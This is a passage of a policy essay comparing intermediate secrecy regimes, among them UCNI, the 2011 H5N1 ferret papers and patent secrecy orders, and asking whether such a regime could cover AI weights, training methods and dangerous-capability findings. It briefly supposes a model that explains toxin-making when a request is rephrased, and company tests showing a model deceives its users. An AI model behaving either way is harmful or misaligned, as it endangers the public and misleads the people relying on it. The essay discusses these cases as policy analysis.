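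UCNI probably owes much of its success to the government's ownership of the information. A physicist in another country can rediscover a law of nature but can't deduce when the guards change shifts at a plant in Tennessee. The government sets that schedule, holds most of the copies, and can change it if it leaks. UCNI is less effective for weapons information that the Department of Energy had already declassified, because officials can't recall copies that people made while it was open.

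### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin created a harder problem while studying whether H5N1, a bird-flu virus, could become contagious among people. The virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections since 2003, but it rarely passed from one person to another.

Fouchier altered the genes of the H5N1 flu virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air between cages. Scientists use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. Kawaoka got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for both projects, and neither was classified. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

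The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts that advises the government, reviewed the manuscripts that autumn. In December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this, so the authors and editors would decide.

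Health officials in Indonesia or Egypt, for example, where the virus was circulating, had a good reason to see the missing details, because they might want to check poultry samples for the same mutations. *Science*, whose editor, Bruce Alberts, had objected to poorly defined categories in 2002, was willing to consider the cuts if the government produced a clear plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked.

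Officials could not make such a plan work. If a federal agency held the full papers, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and no statute like UCNI's clearly protected them. Export rules were another obstacle. Details that the authors had agreed to withhold might lose the exemption for fundamental research, and an American laboratory might then have needed a license to send them to Jakarta. Someone would also have had to decide which of the world's flu researchers to trust.

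In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, including both lead researchers. The group concluded that nobody could set up a system of limited access quickly enough, and favored publishing the full papers after a delay. Many of those present were flu specialists, who had more to gain from publication than biosecurity experts did.

The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further changes to the text. The board said the revised papers did not appear to give information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help surveillance. Fouchier had also made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in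 a letter that officials had arranged the meeting to favor publication.

The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before sending his revised manuscript abroad, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The restriction had lasted about six months and gave governments time to study the risk, but the details the board had wanted to withhold became public.

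### From papers to experiments

On the first day of the board's March meeting, the government issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning biological research that someone could readily misuse to do serious harm. Federal agencies had to check the projects they funded on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins for such research. If they could not reduce the risk otherwise, they could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the work in line with NSDD-189, or stop funding it. The policy kept redaction as an option but did not create a channel for sharing the redacted details with authorized readers, which had just proved very difficult to do.

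Later policies focused on experiments. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a system for reviewing such proposals before funding them. In May 2024 the White House science office combined the separate policies into one. The new policy covered many more microbes and toxins and required additional review for experiments that could create a pandemic threat.

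The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a pause, until a new policy was ready, in federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" (broadly, experiments that make a microbe more harmful or contagious). The order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement.

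Reviewing experiments before they are funded avoids the worst problem of 2012, because an experiment that is never done has no results to withhold. However, a funding rule does not bind a laboratory that uses private or foreign money. The rule also has to define dangerous research before anyone knows the results, which is difficult because ordinary vaccine work often involves changing how a virus grows or spreads. Reviewers still have to decide what is sensitive, but they now judge proposals instead of papers.

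### Three ways to fail

A middle category can fail when agencies apply it too broadly. The Navy and the Interior Department applied the "sensitive but unclassified" label to whole computer systems. According to Knezo, the Defense Department nearly restricted research in a similarly broad way in February 2002, with a draft rule that would have required its approval before researchers could discuss or publish any unclassified work it sponsored. The department withdrew the draft after academics objected.

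A middle category can also give way to classification or openness. Before the United States had a nuclear secrecy law, scientists outside the government agreed among themselves to keep atomic research from people who did not need it. Wartime secrecy and then the Atomic Energy Act replaced their agreement. Cryptography and the bird-flu papers moved from a middle category to openness.

The remaining failure is a leak, in which the restriction stays in force but the information is already public. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office ordered three Israeli computer scientists to keep secret a way of proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had already described it the previous summer at universities and conferences in several countries. Landau reports that the office lifted the order within two days after American scientists and a *New York Times* reporter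 called the NSA. The inventors believed the agency had helped them.

Seven conditions might prevent these failures, and the main cases met them to very different degrees.

| Condition | Cryptography review | UCNI | Bird-flu papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes, two papers |
| Legal basis | No | Yes | No |
| Named decision-maker | NSA, but only to advise | Secretary of energy | Board advised, authors and journals decided |
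| Appeal | Committee of five | Courts | None |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |
| Channel for authorized readers | None | Yes | Planned but never built |
| Few independent discoverers | At first | Yes, for details of particular sites | No, two teams succeeded at about the same time |

Limiting a category to a narrow subject mainly keeps it from spreading to other information. UCNI had such a limit and the Poindexter directive did not, which is probably a large part of why officials could apply SBU to almost anything. But a narrow restriction can still collapse, as the one covering only two papers did. A subject can also grow while its definition stays the same. Cryptography involved a few dozen people in 1982 and was a commercial industry ten years later.

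A legal basis helps a middle category withstand requests for the information and refusals to cooperate. The NSA and the biosecurity board had no such basis, so the NSA relied on goodwill and the board relied on two editors. A legal basis does not help when the information is already public, as the Army found in 1987. A vague law can even cause the category to expand, because it gives officials more power without clear limits.

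Choosing a decision-maker who understands the subject and has authority to act matters more than simply naming one. The NSA had the knowledge but not the authority. The biosecurity board had experts but could only advise, and the Dutch government was making its own decision about the same paper. The secretary of energy has both the knowledge and the authority, at least for the department's own facilities.

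An appeal process protects against unnecessary restrictions, and so against their spread. It can also keep disputes out of the newspapers. Davida knew of no way to appeal, so he and his university protested in public and embarrassed the Patent Office into backing down. An inventor with less support might have stayed silent. In the 1980s the office issued about 350 new secrecy orders a year and received about 50 petitions for relief, according to Landau.

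Expiry dates have a poor record because they do little if renewal is routine. Patent secrecy orders last only a year unless an agency renews them, yet Knezo reports that 4,792 were in effect in the 2002 fiscal year. That is almost fourteen years' worth of new orders at the rate Landau gave. The rate may have changed, and most of the orders covered the government's own technology, but officials must have renewed many of them repeatedly.

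Choosing when a restriction should end is also hard. In 1982 the NSA was working on codes and equipment that it expected to use through 2030, and it still had some machines from soon after the Second World War. A six-month restriction would hardly have helped. For the bird-flu papers, a few months was long enough to review the risk and learn that a longer restriction would not work.

The bird-flu case gives the best evidence for having a channel to authorized readers. *Science* made its cooperation depend on one, and when officials could not provide it, the only options were to publish in full or not at all. UCNI avoids this problem because its main readers are employees, contractors and officials whom the government already knows. The NSA did not need a channel because it asked for deletions that would keep the information from everyone, and few readers complained because few authors had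 to accept them.

For scientific findings, the number of independent discoverers probably matters most. If only one laboratory can obtain a result, persuading its staff not to publish may be enough. If several can, the restriction fails as soon as one publishes. Diffie and Hellman independently discovered an idea that the NSA considered classified, so they were able to publish it. The other conditions do little to prevent this, because they apply to people the government can reach, and the next discoverer may be someone it doesn't know about.

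### Are three cases enough?

These three cases are too few and too biased to show how often intermediate categories fail. People remember disputes that reached the newspapers, so quiet successes are easy to miss. If one of the three papers withdrawn by 1984 contained a method that would have left the NSA unable to read intercepted messages for years, the review may have been worthwhile, and outsiders would have no way to know.

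It is also hard to say which condition made the difference. UCNI had a statute, penalties, a capable agency and information that outsiders could not easily discover. The bird-flu restriction had none of these, so someone comparing only those two cases could attribute the whole difference to the law.

In two other cases, control depended on whether other people already had the information or could work it out, even though the government had strong laws to enforce. The secrecy order on the Israeli scientists was backed by a statute, criminal penalties and a named official, but it failed because the information was already public. In the 1979 case against *The Progressive*, the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, but gave up once similar information had appeared elsewhere.

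This judgment rests on a handful of examples. One good counterexample would weaken it considerably, such as an unclassified finding that many laboratories could have made but that stayed restricted for decades. Such a case would be hard to find, because such an effective restriction would also have hidden most of the evidence.

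## Would a middle category work for AI research?

AI research produces several things that someone might want to restrict without classifying them. One is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who has the file can run the model. Others are companies' methods for training cheaper or better models, and test results showing that a model could help a user do serious harm. A single category would not suit all of these equally, because outsiders may well rediscover a method or repeat a test but cannot rediscover a particular weights file.

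Few people have asked for a middle category for AI research. Most published proposals would have companies guard their secrets better, or have the government help them, without defining a class of unclassified AI research that the law would restrict. The closest official equivalent was a U.S. export rule from January 2025, which the government never enforced.

### Model weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that someone who steals a model's weights can run and adapt the model at once without doing any research. But the owner may hold every copy of the weights file, as the Energy Department does with its guard schedules, so there is something definite to protect.

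In an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups |
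| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The security levels describe how well a company protects a file, not whether it should keep the file secret. At level 2, for example, a company keeps model weights only on servers and never on laptops. A company could protect a model at level 4 for a year and then publish it. The Poindexter directive had combined the decision about whether to keep information secret with the decision about how to protect it.

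Later proposals concentrate on the top level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) drafts requirements for data centers. Both are about stopping theft by foreign states.

### The export rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it would also have been the first export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Companies would have needed a license to send controlled weights to any other country. The rule listed eighteen allies. The National Law Review explained that BIS would normally approve exports to them and refuse exports everywhere else. Companies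 based in the United States or those allied countries could also have stored weights in other countries, except China and others under arms embargoes, if the building met the rule's security standards.

The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS considered computing power a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). The proxy is imperfect, but a company can count its own operations, and no official has to decide whether the model is "sensitive".

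The control did not apply to weights that a company had published, or to closed models less powerful than the best published one. A company would therefore have needed a license to sell its weights to a Brazilian firm, and BIS expected to refuse such licenses. But the company could have posted the same file online for everyone, including the Chinese army. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has good reason not to give it away, though, so the rule could still have stopped private sales and encouraged better security.

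The exclusion for weaker closed models would have worked as an expiry date. Each time someone published a stronger model, the control would have stopped covering closed models weaker than that one. If the best published model were six months behind the best closed one, a new closed model would stay under control for about six months. Patent secrecy orders, by contrast, last as long as officials keep renewing them.

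The rule also covered training methods, but only for foreign data centers that wanted a special status for importing American chips. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the conditions, which required these data centers to give their highest protection to advanced weights and to "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training". They also had to limit how fast data could leave any system connected to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the data center had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte file, this applied to any connection that could send more than about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet line.

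These conditions exempted the intentional publication of weights, data or code. The exemption was consistent with the Commerce Department's earlier advice. In 2024 the department's NTIA, which had run President Carter's seminars on telephone security, recommended that the government monitor openly available models and compare the evidence with set thresholds before changing its policy.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told staff not to enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditors, found in May 2026 that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and that the department should have reported its policy of not enforcing it to Congress.

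Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the Commerce Department has formally repealed the 2025 rule. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but BIS (2026) presented it as a control on remote access to chips and servers. The 2025 rule therefore shows how officials would draw a boundary around model weights, but not whether that boundary would have worked.

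China has used a list of technologies instead of a number. In August 2020 its government added AI technologies such as personalized content recommendation to the list of those that need an export license. The first Trump administration was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change meant ByteDance might need Beijing's approval to include the app's recommendation system. A list like this can cover a method as well as a finished model, but an official has to decide whether a particular system fits the description.

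### Training methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for guarding training methods in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that American companies would be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their methods secret, and that this could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He guessed that American chip controls raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold. If so, one leaked method that cut training costs by two-thirds would cancel the effect of the controls.

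Aschenbrenner did not want a middle category. He compared AI methods to the plans for bombers and submarines, and wanted researchers to have security clearances and work in rooms built for classified material. He thought this was feasible because only a few dozen people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He noted that some trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

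He accepted that such security would slow research, but thought it better for American companies to work at 90 percent of the speed and keep their lead than to lose all of it to theft. This assumes that rivals would otherwise steal everything. If they would steal some methods and work out others for themselves, security would protect less of the lead and still slow research by 10 percent.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe in more detail what protecting methods would involve. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways an adversary could obtain a method, from hacking a laptop to chatting with an employee at a party. They defined five levels of protection to match the levels for weights. At level 3, a company gives documents formal sensitivity labels and divides its research into compartments. At level 4, it reviews what employees publish and restricts their foreign travel. At level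 5, the people who know the most important methods have been cleared, cannot work on them from home, and may have to live on site.

A company at level 3 has in effect built its own version of controlled unclassified information (CUI), and at level 4 it adds a review like the one the NSA ran for cryptography papers. The report offers these as measures companies can choose and does not propose a government category. It deliberately takes no position on which methods companies should share or protect. A company might keep its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. The experts mostly agreed on the basic measures but disagreed about whether the stricter ones were worth the lost productivity.

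Companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that almost everything had been public until a couple of years earlier, but that the leading companies had then stopped publishing their advances. Companies can keep methods secret through employment contracts and trade-secret law, without an official label.

### Findings about dangerous capabilities

Suppose a tester finds that a popular model will explain how to make a toxin when a request is phrased a certain way. Other companies need to know about the weakness, and health officials may want to know how much the model helps. But publishing the exact wording would let anyone repeat the result. The biosecurity board faced the same problem with the bird-flu papers.

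If a model's answer contains nuclear weapon design data, the answer may already be secret by law as Restricted Data. No similar rule covers most biological or computer-security findings.

Unlike the flu researchers, the tester can ask the company to fix the model. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often tell the maker privately and wait an agreed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing, so that the maker has time to fix them. This does not work for a model whose weights are public, because nobody can correct the copies that people have already downloaded.

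A company can also restrict who uses a model. When OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights private and let people apply to use the model over the internet. It said it would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or other harmful purposes. A company could use the same arrangement to control access to dangerous capabilities. For example, it could let a laboratory that studies new viruses get answers that are blocked in the public version.

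Requiring people to apply for access to an AI model creates the channel to trusted users that officials could not build for the bird-flu papers. This is easier with a model because the company runs it on computers it controls and can cut off a user who breaks the rules, whereas officials cannot withdraw a method once a flu researcher has read it. But a private company decides who qualifies, and a rejected applicant cannot challenge the decision in court or request records under the Freedom of Information Act. The arrangement also controls only the use of the model, so people deciding how to handle a paper or a method cannot use it as a guide.

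### A method that halves the cost of training

An example shows how difficult it is to define a category. Suppose an American company plans to train its next model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Its researchers then discover a method that produces an equally capable model with half as many, 0.8 × 10²⁶. The company does not publish the method.

A method that halved the computing power needed to train a language model would be a valuable secret, but only briefly. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that pace, a rival who never learned the method would match its efficiency by other means in about eight months.

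Poindexter's definition required that disclosure or loss of the information could harm some federal interest. A company's own discovery would clearly meet that requirement, because disclosure could help a foreign competitor and the definition listed economic and technological information. It is less clear whether the definition would cover the discovery, because the subjects it listed were government or government-derived information. If the company described the discovery in a report for the Pentagon, the copy in the Pentagon's computer would be sensitive, but the copy in the company's own files might not be.

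The Corson panel's four criteria for restricting university research lead to a different answer, even with China in place of the Soviet Union. The method meets the first two because the field moves quickly and the method is a production technique for a dual-use technology. The third requires a significant near-term military benefit. A Chinese laboratory with plenty of chips and skilled engineers might train a better military model within months, but a laboratory without them would gain little.

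The last criterion is the hardest to apply. It requires that the United States be the only source of the method, or that any other friendly source protect it equally well. In 1982 the panel could look at what foreign scientists had published. But AI companies now keep their best methods secret, so neither the American company nor an official could easily find out whether a laboratory in Zurich already had this one.

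The 2025 threshold applied to weights, so it would not have covered the method. It would also have released the new model from control, because the method cuts the operations needed to train it from above the limit of 10²⁶ to below it. The model is still just as capable and just as useful to a thief.

| Situation | Poindexter's definition | Corson criteria | 2025 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the American company has the method | Sensitive, at least once the government holds it | Restricted if the military benefit is significant and near | Not covered |
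| A Swiss laboratory has it too | No change | Open, unless Swiss controls are as secure | Not covered |
| The company trains its model with the method | Weights sensitive, at least once the government holds them | Depends on the same four questions | Not covered, though the old way would have been |

Officials could lower the threshold as methods improved. If methods kept improving at the historical pace, officials would have to halve it every eight months to keep covering models of the same ability. The threshold would then apply to many companies whose models were no longer remarkable.

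Officials could instead set a threshold for methods, such as any technique that cuts training costs by half. But two methods that each fall short of the threshold could meet it together. If one saves 30 percent and the other saves 30 percent of what remains, the cost falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent of the original. This is a version of the mosaic argument that officials could measure, though they would still have to decide which of the two papers to restrict. The saving may also depend on the size of the model, so a test on a small model might not show whether a method meets the threshold on a larger one.

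### What a category could add

Supporters of a middle category can point to a 2024 case in which prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI files. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, he copied the material into a note-taking program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to his own account. A legal duty to protect such files might have led to better monitoring. But Google already had strong commercial reasons to protect them, and stealing trade secrets was already a crime. Jerry Berman of the ACLU had made a similar point about the Poindexter directive.

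Speed is a better argument for a middle category. Getting security clearances for a research team can take months, and some AI methods lose their value within weeks. If officials had to choose between full classification and no restriction, they might decide too late. With a middle category, they could ask for a short delay, find out who else had the method, and then drop the restriction or replace it with a stronger one.

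Classification is also a poor fit for some harms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some techniques for improving finished models take so few resources that a small team or even one person could use them on a public model. Such a technique might help an amateur make a weapon. The people who most need to know about it, such as model developers and hospital laboratories, mostly lack clearances, but a middle category could let them see it.

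The history of the atomic bomb offers some support for restraint short of classification. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and, after appeals from Leo Szilard, reluctantly agreed not to publish. Early the next year Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Germany and got it wrong. Aschenbrenner argues that the Germans had no published result to check against, so they turned to heavy water, which doomed their project. That probably overstates the effect of one measurement, since the German project also lacked money and priority. Still, the episode shows that voluntary secrecy can help even when a rival can do the same experiment, because the rival may make a mistake. It helped that only a few laboratories in the world were then capable of the work.

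### Vague boundaries and rediscovery

A law would need a definition, and the available ones are broad. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define the methods they discuss as techniques and know-how that "materially improve" AI systems in efficiency, performance or other desirable ways. That scope is sensible for a report on security, but as a legal category it would cover most of what AI researchers try to do. Officials could narrow it to methods with a specific dangerous use, but many of the most valuable methods are general, such as a cheaper way to train a model, which helps with both medical research and missile design.

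Rediscovery is the more serious problem. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model, R1, and published a paper on how it was trained. Outsiders could see that o1 worked through problems at length before answering, so they knew what to aim for. RAND's researchers give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and copy. A training trick that leaves no trace in a model's answers would be easier to keep secret.

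Secrecy also hinders safety research, because the same method can make a model more capable and easier to control. In 2017, researchers including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published a way to train AI systems from people's judgments about which of two behaviors was better. Companies later used this approach to make chatbots follow instructions. RAND's report uses it to show how much an adversary could have gained by stealing a method before publication. But publication let academics and rival companies study the method's failures, such as its tendency to reward answers that merely please people. A reviewer in 2017 would have had to weigh these benefits and risks before anyone knew how the method would be useful.

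Restrictions would also fall heavily on foreign-born researchers. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the share who had earned it in the United States. Export law can apply to what foreign-born researchers see at work inside the United States. The National Law Review noted that the 2025 rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States and in listed allied countries, but a visiting student might not have qualified.

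The rule was stricter about the foreign data centers with special status. They could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country. Anyone who had worked for a private company in those countries needed extra vetting. Such limits may be reasonable for a building full of chips. But applying them to a whole field of research could push out the people whose work gives the United States its lead, and some of them would then work for its competitors.

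### The Bernstein case

Any government review of private papers would also have to comply with the First Amendment. The main test was a case about encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department told him he needed a license, because its rules treated encryption software as a weapon. He sued in 1995.

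Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline in some cases, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. Critics had found much the same defects in the Poindexter directive.

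The decision did not become a binding precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could hear the case. The Commerce Department loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never ruled. Later that year another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Neither court ruled out all restrictions on code. A license system with a narrow subject, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge might have done better in court.

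The reasoning in these cases protects some kinds of AI research more than others. A paper describing a training method is ordinary scientific speech, so a law requiring its author to get permission to publish would be hard to defend. The author would have a weaker case for publishing weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn an idea. Weights are closer to object code, the form of a program that only a machine can readily use, and the 1999 panel left open whether the Constitution protects object code. A prompt that makes a model reveal dangerous instructions is readable, but a court might care more about what it does than about what it expresses.

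Most of these questions did not arise under the 2025 rule because it exempted publication. The government could also rely on contracts, as the Corson panel preferred. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review. A researcher who took federal money on similar terms would be in a weaker position than Bernstein, who had promised the government nothing. Because the First Amendment limits the government rather than private employers, an AI company can generally forbid its staff to publish its trade secrets.

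### Private research and the limits of the analogy

The 1980s dispute was mainly about information the government had produced, paid for or supplied to others. Officials could therefore write rules for their own computers, attach terms to research contracts, or stop giving data to a database company. Most frontier AI research is done by companies that pay for it themselves, so officials have fewer of these options.

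The government has little authority to restrict privately funded AI research. The classification orders generally do not cover it, so an official usually cannot classify a company's training method. The Invention Secrecy Act can cover private inventions, but a company can avoid it by not applying for a patent. CUI covers information that someone holds for the government, not everything a contractor knows. Applying a middle category to private methods would therefore give the government a new power, not a milder alternative to classification.

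The government has other kinds of leverage. It buys AI services and licenses the export of chips, and it could ask for better protection in return. Under the 2025 rule, for example, foreign data centers had to guard "proprietary techniques" in order to import chips. Such conditions bind only those who want what the government offers, so a small company that rents ordinary computers and posts its work online might never have to accept them.

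NSDD-189 also treats the same discovery differently depending on who funds it. If a professor discovers the cost-halving method on a National Science Foundation grant, the directive keeps the work open unless the government classifies it or a statute restricts it. If an engineer at a company discovers it, the directive does not apply, and the employer will probably keep the method secret. A middle category that covered only private research could leave universities free to publish what companies had to protect, while one that covered both would conflict with NSDD-189, which has been policy since 1985.

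Companies' interests have changed as well. The database firms of 1986 sold access to information and fought limits on who could read it. AI companies profit from keeping their methods to themselves, so they might welcome an official reason for secrecy. If a company's tests showed that a new model deceives its users, and the law let the company mark those results as sensitive, it could protect its reputation while claiming to protect the country. The 1982 classification order forbade officials to use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, but it did not bind private companies. A law that let companies apply a sensitivity label would need to ban such use and give someone outside the company the power to check for it.
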